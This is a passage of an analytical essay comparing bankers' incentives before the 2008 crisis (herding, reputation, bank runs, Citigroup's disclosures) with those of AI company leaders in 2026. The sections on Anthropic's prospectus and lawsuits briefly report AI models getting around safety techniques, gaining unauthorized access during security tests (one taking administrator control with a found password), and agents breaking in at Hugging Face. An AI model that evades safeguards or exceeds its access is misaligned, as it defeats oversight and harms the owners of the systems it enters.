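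### China and the prize for being first

National rivalry makes stopping harder in AI than it was in lending. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said it was leading China "by a lot", Condon reported.

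Trump's remark weakens Bessent's argument, because a country that is far ahead can pause briefly with less risk of losing its lead than one that is only just ahead. His answer makes more sense if the aim is to keep the whole lead, but with that aim, no lead would ever be large enough to allow a pause.

Banks also had foreign rivals. Three of First Data's seven lenders were European, and an order binding only American banks might have sent private equity firms to Deutsche Bank or HSBC. But American officials did not think losing buyout fees to European banks would endanger the country, whereas Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

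The prize for winning may also be larger in AI. A bank that missed the First Data deal in April could still bid for the Hilton deal in July. But a small lead in AI could grow if the best models help build their successors, and a company that fell behind might never catch up.

In the game with a shared loss, suppose that finishing first is worth 50. A firm that races alone is sure to win, while two racing firms have an even chance, so each can expect 25. Racing is now the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the loss is below 250, up from 90. If the loss is between 250 and 450, each firm wants to race only if the other holds back. Each then has a reason to persuade its rival that it will never stop, and publicly promising to pause puts a firm at a disadvantage.

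That calculation depends on first place being worth far more than second and on the winner being able to keep it. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, being first is worth much less, and a firm loses much less by pausing. Leaders who say they would lose too much by slowing down are therefore also predicting that their rivals would not catch up with a winner, or would catch up too late to matter.

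## Reputation: being wrong in company

A chief executive who held back during the boom risked his own reputation as well as his bank's fees. If no crash came, people would remember him for missing the profits. If he joined in and the crash came, he could point out that his rivals had made the same mistake.

In August 1931, a month after a banking crisis in Germany, the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruin comes, is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows" and so escapes blame, rather than one who has foresight.

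Keynes also explained how a convention could ruin many banks together. Banks usually lent up to 70 or 80 percent of the value of a loan's collateral, which left a margin in case prices fell. By 1931 the prices of many important commodities had fallen by 40 or 50 percent. Banks that had kept to the customary margin were all in trouble at once, and each could truthfully say it had followed normal practice.

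Keynes mostly thought that bankers were blind, though his remark sounds like an accusation of cynicism. He wrote that their work required them to keep up appearances, and that after a lifetime of this they did not question their own position "until it is too late". Reputational herding requires someone who has doubts, or at least evidence that should cause them, and who follows his peers anyway to protect his name. A banker who never looks for danger is therefore not herding in this sense.

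### Why agreement looks like ability

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore valuable information of their own. Copying is bad for society, but it can be rational for managers who worry about what future employers will think of them.

In one model of reputational herding, one manager decides whether to invest, and another watches and then decides. Able managers have useful information about whether the investment will pay, while poor managers have only noise, and neither manager knows which type he is. Able managers tend to agree because they see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, 2011), so observers treat agreement as a sign of ability.

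A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Two managers, Anna and Ben, decide in turn, with Anna first, and each is able with probability 1/2. Two able managers always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. Out of 160 pairs, 40 consist of two able managers, and all 40 agree. Of the other 120, 60 agree and 60 disagree.

So 100 pairs agree. Ben is able in 60 of them. In 40 of those both are able, and in 20 only he is. Agreement raises the probability that Ben is able from 1/2 to 3/5. Of the 60 pairs that disagree, Ben is able in 20, so disagreement lowers the probability to 1/3. Ben looks better if he agrees with Anna, even before anyone knows whether the investment will pay off.

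Now suppose that able managers are right three times in four, poor ones are right half the time, and the result comes in.

| Result | Pairs out of 160 | Pairs in which Ben is able | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben both right | 70 | 45 | 64% |
| Anna and Ben both wrong | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Ben right, Anna wrong | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Ben wrong, Anna right | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Ben's reputation doesn't change if he and Anna are both wrong, but it is ruined if he alone is wrong. Being right alone helps him no more than being wrong along with her.

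Suppose Anna has invested, but Ben's information tells him to hold back. He and Anna are equally likely to be right, so if he follows his own information, he can expect a reputation of about 33 percent, the average of 50 and 17 percent. If he copies her and people believe he followed his own information, he can expect 57 percent. If people realize he would have copied her regardless of his information, his reputation stays at 50 percent, which is still better than 33 percent.

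Ben may lose his employer money by copying Anna. When the odds are even and a crash would cost the bank more than a boom would earn, the bank should hold back, but Ben invests. His copying also misleads anyone listening to the two of them. Two honest managers who agree are right 70 percent of the time, whereas Anna alone is right 62.5 percent of the time. If Ben merely copies her, their agreement is no more reliable than her opinion alone, and the same would be true if ten managers copied her.

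Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually does not. If everyone already thinks a boom is more likely than a crash, a manager knows that predicting a crash will probably turn out to be wrong, so he follows an optimistic colleague even if able managers' information is independent. This makes reputational herding easier to start, because the audience only has to think one outcome is more likely than the other.

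Ottaviani and Sørensen also distinguish reputational herding from "statistical herding", in which people copy others because they learn from them. A trader who bought super-senior tranches after seeing UBS buy them might honestly have concluded that they were safe. Such a trader would copy UBS even if nobody were watching, unlike a manager who copies to protect his reputation.

### Hiding a loss until others admit theirs

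Raghuram Rajan, who warned central bankers about herding in 2005, had studied a related problem in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (1994), which considers bank managers who care about the near future. When a borrower gets into trouble, such a manager can admit the loss or lend the borrower more money so that the old loan still looks healthy. If other banks are reporting good profits, a loss looks like the manager's own fault, so he hides it. Once his peers admit losses, people blame the economy and he can admit his own. Rajan found evidence consistent with this theory in New England's banking crisis of the early 1990s.

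The Bank of England paper *Curbing the Credit Cycle* (Aikman, Haldane and Nelson, 2010) builds a model on Rajan's idea. A bank with a bad asset can sell it and take a sure loss, or gamble in a way that may hide the loss for now but costs more later. Gambling becomes more tempting as the economy improves, because people then blame losses on incompetence. It also becomes more tempting as more banks gamble, because a bank that reports a loss then stands out more. In very good times all the banks gamble, and in bad times they all sell and take the loss. In between, each does what it expects the others to do. When bankers care more about their short-term reputations, a weaker boom is enough to start the gambling.

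Aikman and his co-authors call the effect of good times the "Prince constraint", after Charles Prince's remark about dancing. The name fits his own explanation poorly, because he said he feared losing clients and staff to rivals. Those losses would have hurt Citigroup even if nobody had thought less of him.

Prince saw people at Citigroup struggle to admit a loss. In early autumn 2007 he insisted on meeting Michael Raynes, who ran the CDO desk, to hear from him directly. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Raynes was "scared to death" and, he later gathered, expected to be fired on the spot. Raynes described the trouble as a dip, after which Citigroup could charge more because some competitors would have left. Prince took this as a sales pitch, since people "don't usually kick themselves out of a job". He thought Raynes's superiors were sincere but defensive, and said this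 was why banks take a bad loan away from the person who made it and assign it to someone else.

The men on the CDO desk were afraid of looking bad to their boss, whatever other banks were doing. But Prince also described how a rival's admission of losses directly influenced Citigroup's own. Trading in super-senior tranches had dried up, so the bank had to estimate their value with several models. After a competitor announced a big write-down, Citigroup worked backwards from it to the values the competitor must have used and treated those as another model. Prince recalled that the bank finally averaged the results.

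Banks waiting for each other would act that way, but so would an honest bank that had no market price and wanted to learn from a rival's estimate. The banks were also receiving the same bad news. Prince pointed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to a chart on which the price of triple-A mortgage securities had almost recovered by September and then "falls off a cliff" after the October downgrades. Rating agencies downgraded about $165 billion of mortgage-related securities in the second half of October, according to Citi (2011), in a letter to the television program 60 Minutes. The downgrades could explain why several banks announced large losses within weeks of one another, even if none had been hiding anything.

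### "Like a lunatic"

Prince asked the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to imagine that he had known about Citigroup's super-senior tranches in the spring of 2007, soon after HSBC's warning about its American mortgages, and had told Tom Maheras, one of the heads of the investment bank, to sell triple-A securities. Maheras would have asked why, and Prince thought he "would have sounded like a lunatic" answering that he feared the worst property crisis since the Depression, with losses reaching even the safest tranches.

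Much of the financial establishment would have sided with Maheras. Prince thought his chief risk officer would have cited Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who had reportedly called super-senior tranches as safe as US government bonds. Citigroup's chief economist did not expect a serious recession. Several agencies had regulators working inside the bank. Prince had built his career as a lawyer and had no background in bonds, yet he would have been overruling what he called the largest bond business on Wall Street.

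The scene Prince imagined resembles the case that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, in which the audience already leans so far one way that a dissenter expects to look foolish. But by his own account Prince had no doubts to suppress, since he neither knew about the holdings nor foresaw the crisis. He was also imagining the scene three years later, when he had good reason to make dissent look impossible. His story suggests that a warning would have embarrassed him, but it is not evidence that fear of embarrassment kept him or anyone else quiet.

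Prince came closer to Keynes when he compared himself with his rivals. He had wondered whether he missed the danger because he had not worked in bonds. But Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which were smaller, more focused and run by experienced market people, had "missed the same issue". If experts made the same mistake, it is weaker evidence that Prince, a lawyer, lacked ability. Observers in the table draw the same reasonable inference when Anna and Ben are both wrong. However, Prince's list leaves out Goldman Sachs, which had got out of subprime, and the competitors of UBS that began to cut back in 2006.

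Citigroup later made the same defense as a company in a letter to 60 Minutes. It said it had failed to foresee the collapse "like virtually every other financial institution", and quoted Bernanke and Paulson saying that the trouble was contained. Both defenses came after the losses, so they show that bankers could use this excuse in 2010 but don't show that they had counted on it in 2006.

### Richard Bowen's warnings

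Richard Bowen voiced his doubts. Citigroup promoted him in early 2006 to check the quality of the more than $90 billion of mortgages it bought from other lenders each year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Official Transcript* (2010). That June he found a serious problem in a program that bought $50 billion of mortgages a year and checked only a sample of them afterwards. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that 60 percent of the loans he surveyed did not meet Citigroup's own standards. Citigroup had guaranteed to the investors who bought these mortgages that the loans met those standards.

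CBS News reported that Bowen sent managers weekly messages about the risks. On 3 November 2007, the day before Citigroup disclosed its $55 billion of subprime exposure, he e-mailed three senior executives and Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who sat on Citigroup's board. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010) quotes the e-mail's warning of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses". Bowen asked for an investigation by officers outside his division.

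Accounts of what happened to Bowen differ. InvestmentNews' *Why does the SEC protect banks' dirty secrets?* says Citigroup stripped him of his responsibilities soon after the e-mail, and CJR says the bank demoted him and forced him out. Citigroup denies retaliating "in any way, shape or form". It says managers commended Bowen in 2006 and 2007 for raising the problems, and that the bank had already investigated the problems and dismissed the head of the group responsible. It also says a reorganization changed his job in early 2008 without affecting his pay or seniority, and that he later left by agreement.

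Citi adds that the people who changed Bowen's job did not know about his November e-mail. But they worked in the mortgage unit where he had been complaining since 2006, so they could have known about his warnings anyway. Both sides agree that his duties changed within months of his sending the e-mail, though the public evidence does not settle why.

Even on the worst reading, the case provides little evidence about herding among chief executives. Bowen was contradicting his own managers, not the opinion of the whole industry, and he had evidence from their loan files. His warnings also concerned the consumer bank, whereas Citi attributes $31 billion of losses to mortgage securities in its investment bank. The case is better evidence about the risks of speaking up inside a bank. Colleagues who saw Bowen lose his responsibilities may have concluded that warnings were bad for a career, whether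 or not his warnings were the reason.

### Whether boards forgave shared mistakes

If being wrong alongside rivals protects a chief executive, his directors should be more forgiving when those rivals have lost money too. Prince's departure from Citigroup doesn't fit this idea well. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when he resigned, "we didn't realize that other people had very similar problems". Citigroup's directors had reason to think its $8 billion loss was unusual, yet several spent days urging him to stay.

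Prince said that nobody had asked him to leave. The loss had happened while he was in charge, and he advised the directors that the bank needed a leader with "a reservoir of credibility", because his own would be exhausted. By this account, he held himself to a harsher standard than his board did, based on the size of the loss. But the account is his own, and having lost his job, he had reason to remember his colleagues as wanting to keep him.

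Stanley O'Neal lost his job at Merrill Lynch at about the same time, after its $7.9 billion of write-downs. Goldman Sachs had just profited from its bets against mortgages, so directors at both banks could see a rival doing much better. This fits the idea that boards compare chief executives with their peers, but directors might have acted on losses that large even if every bank had suffered them. Two famous departures in one autumn are not enough to decide between these explanations. That would take records from many banks, showing whether equal losses led to fewer departures in quarters when rivals also lost money.

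There is better evidence of comparison while profits were rising, when investors measured bank chiefs against their rivals every quarter. A chief executive could have learned from this that falling behind was dangerous without finding out whether being wrong along with his rivals would protect him in a crash.

### When nobody is left to assign blame

The argument about AI leaders has to rest mostly on inference, because the evidence on their reputations comes largely from a few months of public statements. One clear difference from banking is that human extinction would leave nobody to assign blame, so AI leaders would have none to share. Investors, journalists and a federal commission did judge the bankers.

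Suppose a leader privately believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, but announces that it is safe. The announcement will look right if people survive, and nobody will be left to criticize it if they don't. The leader therefore risks no embarrassment by reassuring people. This would be true even if no other AI company existed, so concern for reputation can favor reassurance about extinction without any herding.

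Other catastrophes would leave people alive to pass judgment. If an AI system killed a million people, the survivors would certainly look for someone to blame, probably starting with the company that built it, just as most of the blame for the break-in at Hugging Face fell on OpenAI.

A company can spread the blame for an accident more easily if it used the same safeguards as everyone else. Those safeguards would serve the same purpose as the customary margin on a loan in 1931. A firm whose tests matched the industry's could say that no reasonable developer would have done more, while a firm that had tried an unusual method, even one that was better on average, would have to defend its choice alone. The common safety standards that Dario Amodei wants could improve the worst safeguards, but they could also give every firm the same excuse and a reason not to go beyond the standard.

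False alarms fit the theory best, because everyone survives them. Yann LeCun's mockery of Amodei's 2019 warning shows that critics can hold an apparent false alarm against someone for years. If a slowdown in 2026 proved needless, Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk could each point out that the others had wanted one too. That gives a worried leader a reason to wait until others will join them before speaking. But Amodei published his essay before the other three endorsed it, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was simply following the other.

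Reputation can also matter long before any disaster, as when agreeing with Anna improved Ben's standing before the result was known. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of extinction forecasts, so outsiders deciding whom to believe may rely heavily on which experts agree. That could make the pressure to conform stronger in AI than in banking, where losses eventually exposed bad judgment.

This pressure depends on people expecting able experts to agree, or on most of the audience already favoring one answer. Neither condition clearly holds in AI, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia give very different estimates of the danger. If two able experts are as likely to disagree as any other pair, observers can't learn anything about ability from disagreement, and their estimate for Ben stays at 1/2 whatever he does.

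Another possible explanation for Huang's dissent is his high reputation. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, implies that people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. As head of the leading AI chipmaker, Huang can survive being wrong alone. But he also has a commercial reason to disagree, so his dissent is weak evidence for the model.

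### Staff, investors and governments

In early 2007, most of the people whose opinion Prince cared about, including his traders, the rating agencies and the regulators, thought the top tranches were safe. An AI leader faces audiences that disagree with each other, so a statement that one audience finds sensible may sound foolish to another.

Researchers seem to push the leaders of AI companies to warn about the danger. A lab leader who was alone in calling it negligible might struggle to keep safety staff, judging by Jacob Coxon's resignation and the claim that OpenAI's pause kept some researchers from leaving. But people who worry about AI are more likely to join a safety team, and researchers who think the danger is exaggerated may prefer a leader who says so.

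Bank shareholders would probably have punished O'Meara if he had told them that Lehman's mortgages were dangerous. The evidence from 2026 on whether investors punish AI leaders for warning of danger is mixed. Chip companies' shares fell after Amodei called for slower development, but Anthropic still completed a record-setting share sale. Investors have so far tolerated warnings from companies that keep building. They might react very differently to a chief executive who stopped work for a year while every rival continued, which no leading company has tried.

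Governments both discourage and encourage warnings from AI leaders. The Trump administration opposes a pause, so a leader who was alone in asking for one might lose influence in Washington. Legislators who want outside audits are more receptive to warnings. After a serious accident, officials would probably be hardest on a leader who had told them there was nothing to worry about.

If reputation were driving AI leaders' statements, one would expect them to sound like the people whose approval they most need, and therefore to split into camps. They have roughly done so, but commercial interests and different information could also explain the split. Anonymous surveys would help to separate these causes. Researchers could ask staff at each company to estimate the risk privately, then compare the answers with what the same people say under their own names. If fear for their reputations keeps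 them from speaking candidly, the private estimates should differ from the public ones, and the direction of the difference would show whether they feel pressed to sound calmer or more alarmed than they are.

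## When a warning causes the loss: bank runs and disclosure law

Unlike most warnings, a banker's warning that his bank may run short of cash can cause what it describes, because it gives the bank's lenders a reason to take their money out. A bank's chief executive therefore had a reason to sound calm even if he cared nothing for his reputation.

### A run in numbers

Suppose a bank owns loans that will pay back 100 if it holds them to the end but would sell for only 80 in a hurry. It owes 90 to lenders who can demand their money tomorrow. If none of them do, the bank collects 100, repays 90 and keeps 10. If they all do, it has to sell the loans for 80, cannot repay the last 10, and fails, even though the loans are just as good.

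A lender who expects the others to keep their money in the bank should stay too and earn the interest, but one who expects them to leave should try to get out first, because the bank can pay the first to leave in full and will have nothing for the last. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of this problem in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), which shows that the same sound bank can survive or collapse depending on what its depositors expect of one another. Anything that shifts those expectations can start a run, and one of their examples was a bad earnings report.

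A run can make the bank insolvent even if some lenders stay. To pay out 4, the bank must sell loans that would have been worth 5. If lenders owed 40 withdraw, it sells loans worth 50 and keeps loans worth 50, which just cover the 50 it still owes, so any further withdrawal makes it insolvent.

Now suppose the chief executive learns that the loans will pay back only 96. The bank can still repay everyone if its lenders stay, but it can withstand fewer withdrawals.

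| Amount withdrawn | Left for the owners if the loans are worth 100 | Left for the owners if the loans are worth 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | −4 |
| 60 | −5 | −9 |

The bank can now pay out at most 24 and survive, down from 40. If the chief executive announces the bad news, lenders learn that a smaller run would ruin the bank, and each has to guess how the others will react. He might save a solvent bank by keeping quiet, and the lenders might be better off.

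However, a chief executive whose bank held loans worth only 85 would have the same reason to sound confident. The bank could not repay everyone, so lenders who believed him and stayed would bear the losses that those who left early escaped. Because executives of sound and unsound banks have the same reason to reassure lenders, lenders can learn little from the reassurance. This pressure is not herding, because it would make bankers sound alike even if none of them listened to the others.

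In September 2007, true news started a run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings after learning that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, although the support was meant to keep Northern Rock open. British deposit insurance at the time covered savings in full only up to £2,000. Diamond and Dybvig had recommended deposit insurance for this problem, because a fully insured depositor doesn't need to worry about what other depositors do.

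Some admissions were less dangerous. HSBC, which had a huge base of deposits and many other businesses, warned of large mortgage losses in February 2007 and suffered no run. The pressure to reassure was strongest at the investment banks, which relied on overnight loans.

### Bear Stearns's last assurances

On Monday, 10 March 2008, traders heard rumors that Bear Stearns was short of cash. The bank said there was "absolutely no truth" to them. On Wednesday its chief executive, Alan Schwartz, told CNBC, "We don't see any pressure on our liquidity, let alone a liquidity crisis." By Thursday night Bear Stearns was telling officials that it might not be able to open normally the next day. The Federal Reserve arranged an emergency loan on Friday, and on Sunday JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the bank for $2 a share, a price it later raised to $10.

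Bear Stearns's pool of cash and easily sold assets fell from $18.1 billion to $11.5 billion that Tuesday, then recovered to $12.4 billion on Wednesday. Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American disclosure law, gave the Senate these figures in April 2008. The pool was down to about $2 billion by Thursday night, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

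Schwartz said he saw no pressure a day after the bank lost more than a third of its available cash. He may have meant that it could still meet every demand for payment, which was true on Wednesday, but "no pressure" is hard to reconcile with Tuesday's loss.

It is also hard to say what he should have told CNBC. If he had disclosed Tuesday's withdrawals, Thursday's would probably have come sooner. Refusing to answer might have alarmed lenders almost as much. His assurance did not save the bank, since lenders knew he would have said much the same whether or not it was in trouble.

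### Citigroup's $13 billion

Disclosure law is supposed to counteract this pressure. A publicly traded company may not mislead investors about important facts, even if the truth would frighten them. Citigroup's statements about its mortgage holdings became one of the best-known cases of the crisis.

According to the SEC (2010), Citigroup told investors four times that its investment bank had cut its subprime exposure from $24 billion at the end of 2006 to about $13 billion. It said this on an earnings call on 20 July 2007, eleven days after Charles Prince's remark about dancing, and on a call with bond investors a week later. It repeated the figure in an early announcement of results on 1 October and on an earnings call on 15 October.

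The $13 billion figure excluded Citigroup's super-senior tranches and its "liquidity puts", which were promises to buy CDO debt back from investors if nobody else would. In its notice of the lawsuit, the SEC (2010) put the omitted exposure at about $43 billion. Citigroup had therefore told investors of less than a quarter of the total. On 4 November, twenty days after the last of these statements, it disclosed exposure of $55 billion.

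People inside the bank had the larger figure. Senior managers began collecting information on subprime exposure in April 2007 for possible disclosure. Their internal documents included the super-senior tranches and liquidity puts from the start, with a note that they bore little risk of default. Gary Crittenden, the finance chief, was briefed in detail in early September on how to value the tranches. That month Arthur Tildesley, the head of investor relations, received information about whether leaving them out could mislead investors. The SEC found that both men helped draft the 1 October statement and approved it.

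Citigroup agreed in July 2010 to pay a $75 million penalty. Crittenden agreed to pay $100,000 and Tildesley $80,000. None of them admitted or denied the findings. The final judgment against the bank came on 8 October 2010, according to NYU's record of the case. Citigroup's revenue was about $100 billion a year, so it took in the amount of its penalty in less than seven hours. A fine that small would hardly persuade frightened executives to tell the truth, though they may care more about being named in an SEC order.

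The SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive investors, because carelessness is enough to violate the antifraud provision it used against the bank. An innocent explanation is plausible for July, because managers who thought the tranches were almost free of risk may not have considered them subprime exposure. That explanation is much weaker for October, after Crittenden's briefing and the discussion that reached Tildesley.

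The SEC's account also does not show that Citigroup hid the tranches for fear of a run. When Citigroup disclosed them, its shares fell and Prince resigned, but its lenders did not bring it down, and it survived for almost a year before the government put money into it. Disclosure was apparently less dangerous for a large bank with insured deposits than for Bear Stearns.

### The safe harbor and its stock phrases

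Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, summed up the rule that Citigroup had broken: "if you choose to speak, speak in full and not in half-truths." Congress had loosened the rules for predictions in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under that law, investors who sue over a failed forecast lose if the company labeled it as a forecast and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Lawyers call this protection the safe harbor for forward-looking statements.

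The safe harbor applies to private lawsuits but not to SEC cases, and it does not protect statements about the present. It can cover an executive who says "we expect subprime losses to stay small" but not one who says "our subprime exposure is $13 billion."

Congress wanted companies to share their forecasts, but it also gave lawyers a reason to attach long lists of dangers in familiar wording. A company loses almost nothing by adding a warning but may lose a lawsuit by omitting one. Lawyers have good reason to reuse phrases that a judge has already accepted. New wording also attracts attention, because an analyst who spots a new sentence about lenders' confidence will ask what has changed. Vague optimism is fairly safe as well, since judges often dismiss it as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on.

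A bank that feared a run could therefore list "loss of access to funding" among dozens of other dangers, where few lenders would notice it, while its chief executive sounded confident on television. Banks' reports could also resemble one another simply because their lawyers had read the same court decisions. Anyone looking for herding in the risk sections of annual reports would first have to remove this legal language.

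### AI warnings and the markets

A chief executive who calls an AI model dangerous does not make it more dangerous. Warnings can even reduce the danger if they attract safety researchers or persuade legislators to act. At least on catastrophe risk, AI leaders therefore lack a main reason bankers had to reassure the public.

Warnings could still do harm more slowly. A leader who describes AI as powerful enough to end the world may convince rivals or governments that they must have it first. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that belief in inevitable doom was self-fulfilling, presumably because people who have given up do not try to prevent it. Bear Stearns lost most of its ready money in a day, but these effects would take months or years and depend on many people's choices.

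Investors could react to the slowdown calls of September 2026 when markets opened on Monday, 14 September. Amodei had published his essay that Saturday. In Asia, the chipmaker SK Hynix closed down more than 6 percent and Samsung more than 4 percent, according to the Chinese report *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026), which cited CNBC. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so stock market investors could judge it only through backers such as SoftBank.

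American investors sold shares in chipmakers and bought shares in some of the chipmakers' biggest customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centers and keep profiting from the ones they already had (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down only 0.48 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Rising oil prices and interest rates contributed to that fall. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced a halt to training. The day's prices therefore reflect how investors react to talk of a slowdown, and an actual halt might hurt AI companies' shares far more.

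Even a steep fall in share prices doesn't drain a company's cash the way a run does. A shareholder who wants to leave has to find a buyer, and the company keeps the money it raised when it first sold the shares, whereas a lender who refuses to renew an overnight loan takes cash out of the bank. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion it had raised, according to *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, a podcast discussion of the company's finances (Lorica, 2026). Frightened investors could not have demanded that cash back the next morning.

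### Catastrophe in a prospectus

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. American law requires this document before a company first sells shares to the public. The safe harbor does not cover such a sale. If a statement in the document is misleading, investors can recover losses from the company even if it made an honest mistake, and its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too.

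Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared the concern. It warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which could make its measurements of their alignment less reliable, and doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

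The company also reported that four of its models had already gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to take control as an administrator. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a share offering. By her count, Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

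The length of a risk section is weak evidence of candor. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also had little choice about mentioning extinction, because Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had publicly put the chance of it above 10 percent seven weeks earlier. If the company had left the subject out, investors who later lost money could have accused it of telling a half-truth.

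The State of AI, a commentary site, had argued in September that talking about extinction had been unusually easy for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors. A prospectus signed by the company's officers and directors would be a harder test. Anthropic passed in that its prospectus kept the warning. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted "to sound as much as possible like a normal company".

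SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had gone through the same process five months earlier with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that an earlier draft was far more cautious than Musk's public statements, warning that the company's planned data centers in space and settlements on Mars relied on unproven technology and might never make money. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far, SpaceX did not include a comparable warning about human survival, although Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown that September.

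Musk's lawyers had to tone down his optimism, and Anthropic's prospectus expressed Amodei's alarm more calmly, if Mowshowitz is right. Both prospectuses sounded more ordinary than the companies' chief executives did elsewhere. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027, according to Xinhua. If its lawyers then copy Anthropic's sentences about extinction, the similarity will be weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe.

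### What a listing could change

The warning did not deter investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any first share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). On 19 November the shares closed their first day up 17 percent, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

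The pressure may come later, from quarterly comparisons with rivals like those bank chiefs faced. If OpenAI releases a stronger model, analysts might decide Anthropic is slow and too safe, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. The safe harbor can now also protect Amodei's forecasts on earnings calls if he attaches the usual cautions. Both changes would favor confident forecasts with standard warnings.

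Amodei is better protected from shareholders than Prince was. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders can largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. Shareholders who dislike Amodei's warnings would struggle to remove him. They can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

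Anthropic's spending commitments could put it in a position closer to a bank's. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, by Mills's figure, and must make some of those payments whether or not it needs the computers, but its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. The cash in the prospectus and the proceeds of the share sale total about $213 billion, less than a third of the commitment. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could trigger defaults on other contracts and lose access to the computers it runs on.

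A bank borrows overnight to fund loans that last for years. Anthropic is in a similar position because its customers can leave soon but its bills last for years, although it has far more cash in hand than Bear Stearns had. In a slump, its leaders might hesitate to admit that customers were leaving, because the admission could drive away more customers and make new lenders wary. They might also hesitate to say that a particular model was unsafe to connect to a company's systems. A statement that AI might kill everyone within ten years gives customers much less reason to cancel now. So this pressure would mainly affect what leaders say about sales and product faults, and a company could keep warning about extinction while playing down both.

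### Lawsuits over claims of safety

Consumer protection law gives AI companies a reason not to reassure the public. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users, and the courts have not yet decided.

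The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). SpaceX had disclosed in its prospectus that agencies around the world were inquiring about AI, consumer protection and other subjects, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters.

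These cases concern harm to users and faulty safeguards, not human extinction. As in the Citigroup case, officials are asking whether a company's public assurances matched what it knew. An AI company now takes a legal risk by calling its product safe, which it could avoid by making no such promise.

But a detailed warning can also be a legal risk. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In a case like that, a company's earlier description of the fault could help prove that it foresaw the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that a chief executive talk about catastrophe in general rather than describe what went wrong in last month's tests.

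## Pay, rescue and belief: whether the bankers meant it

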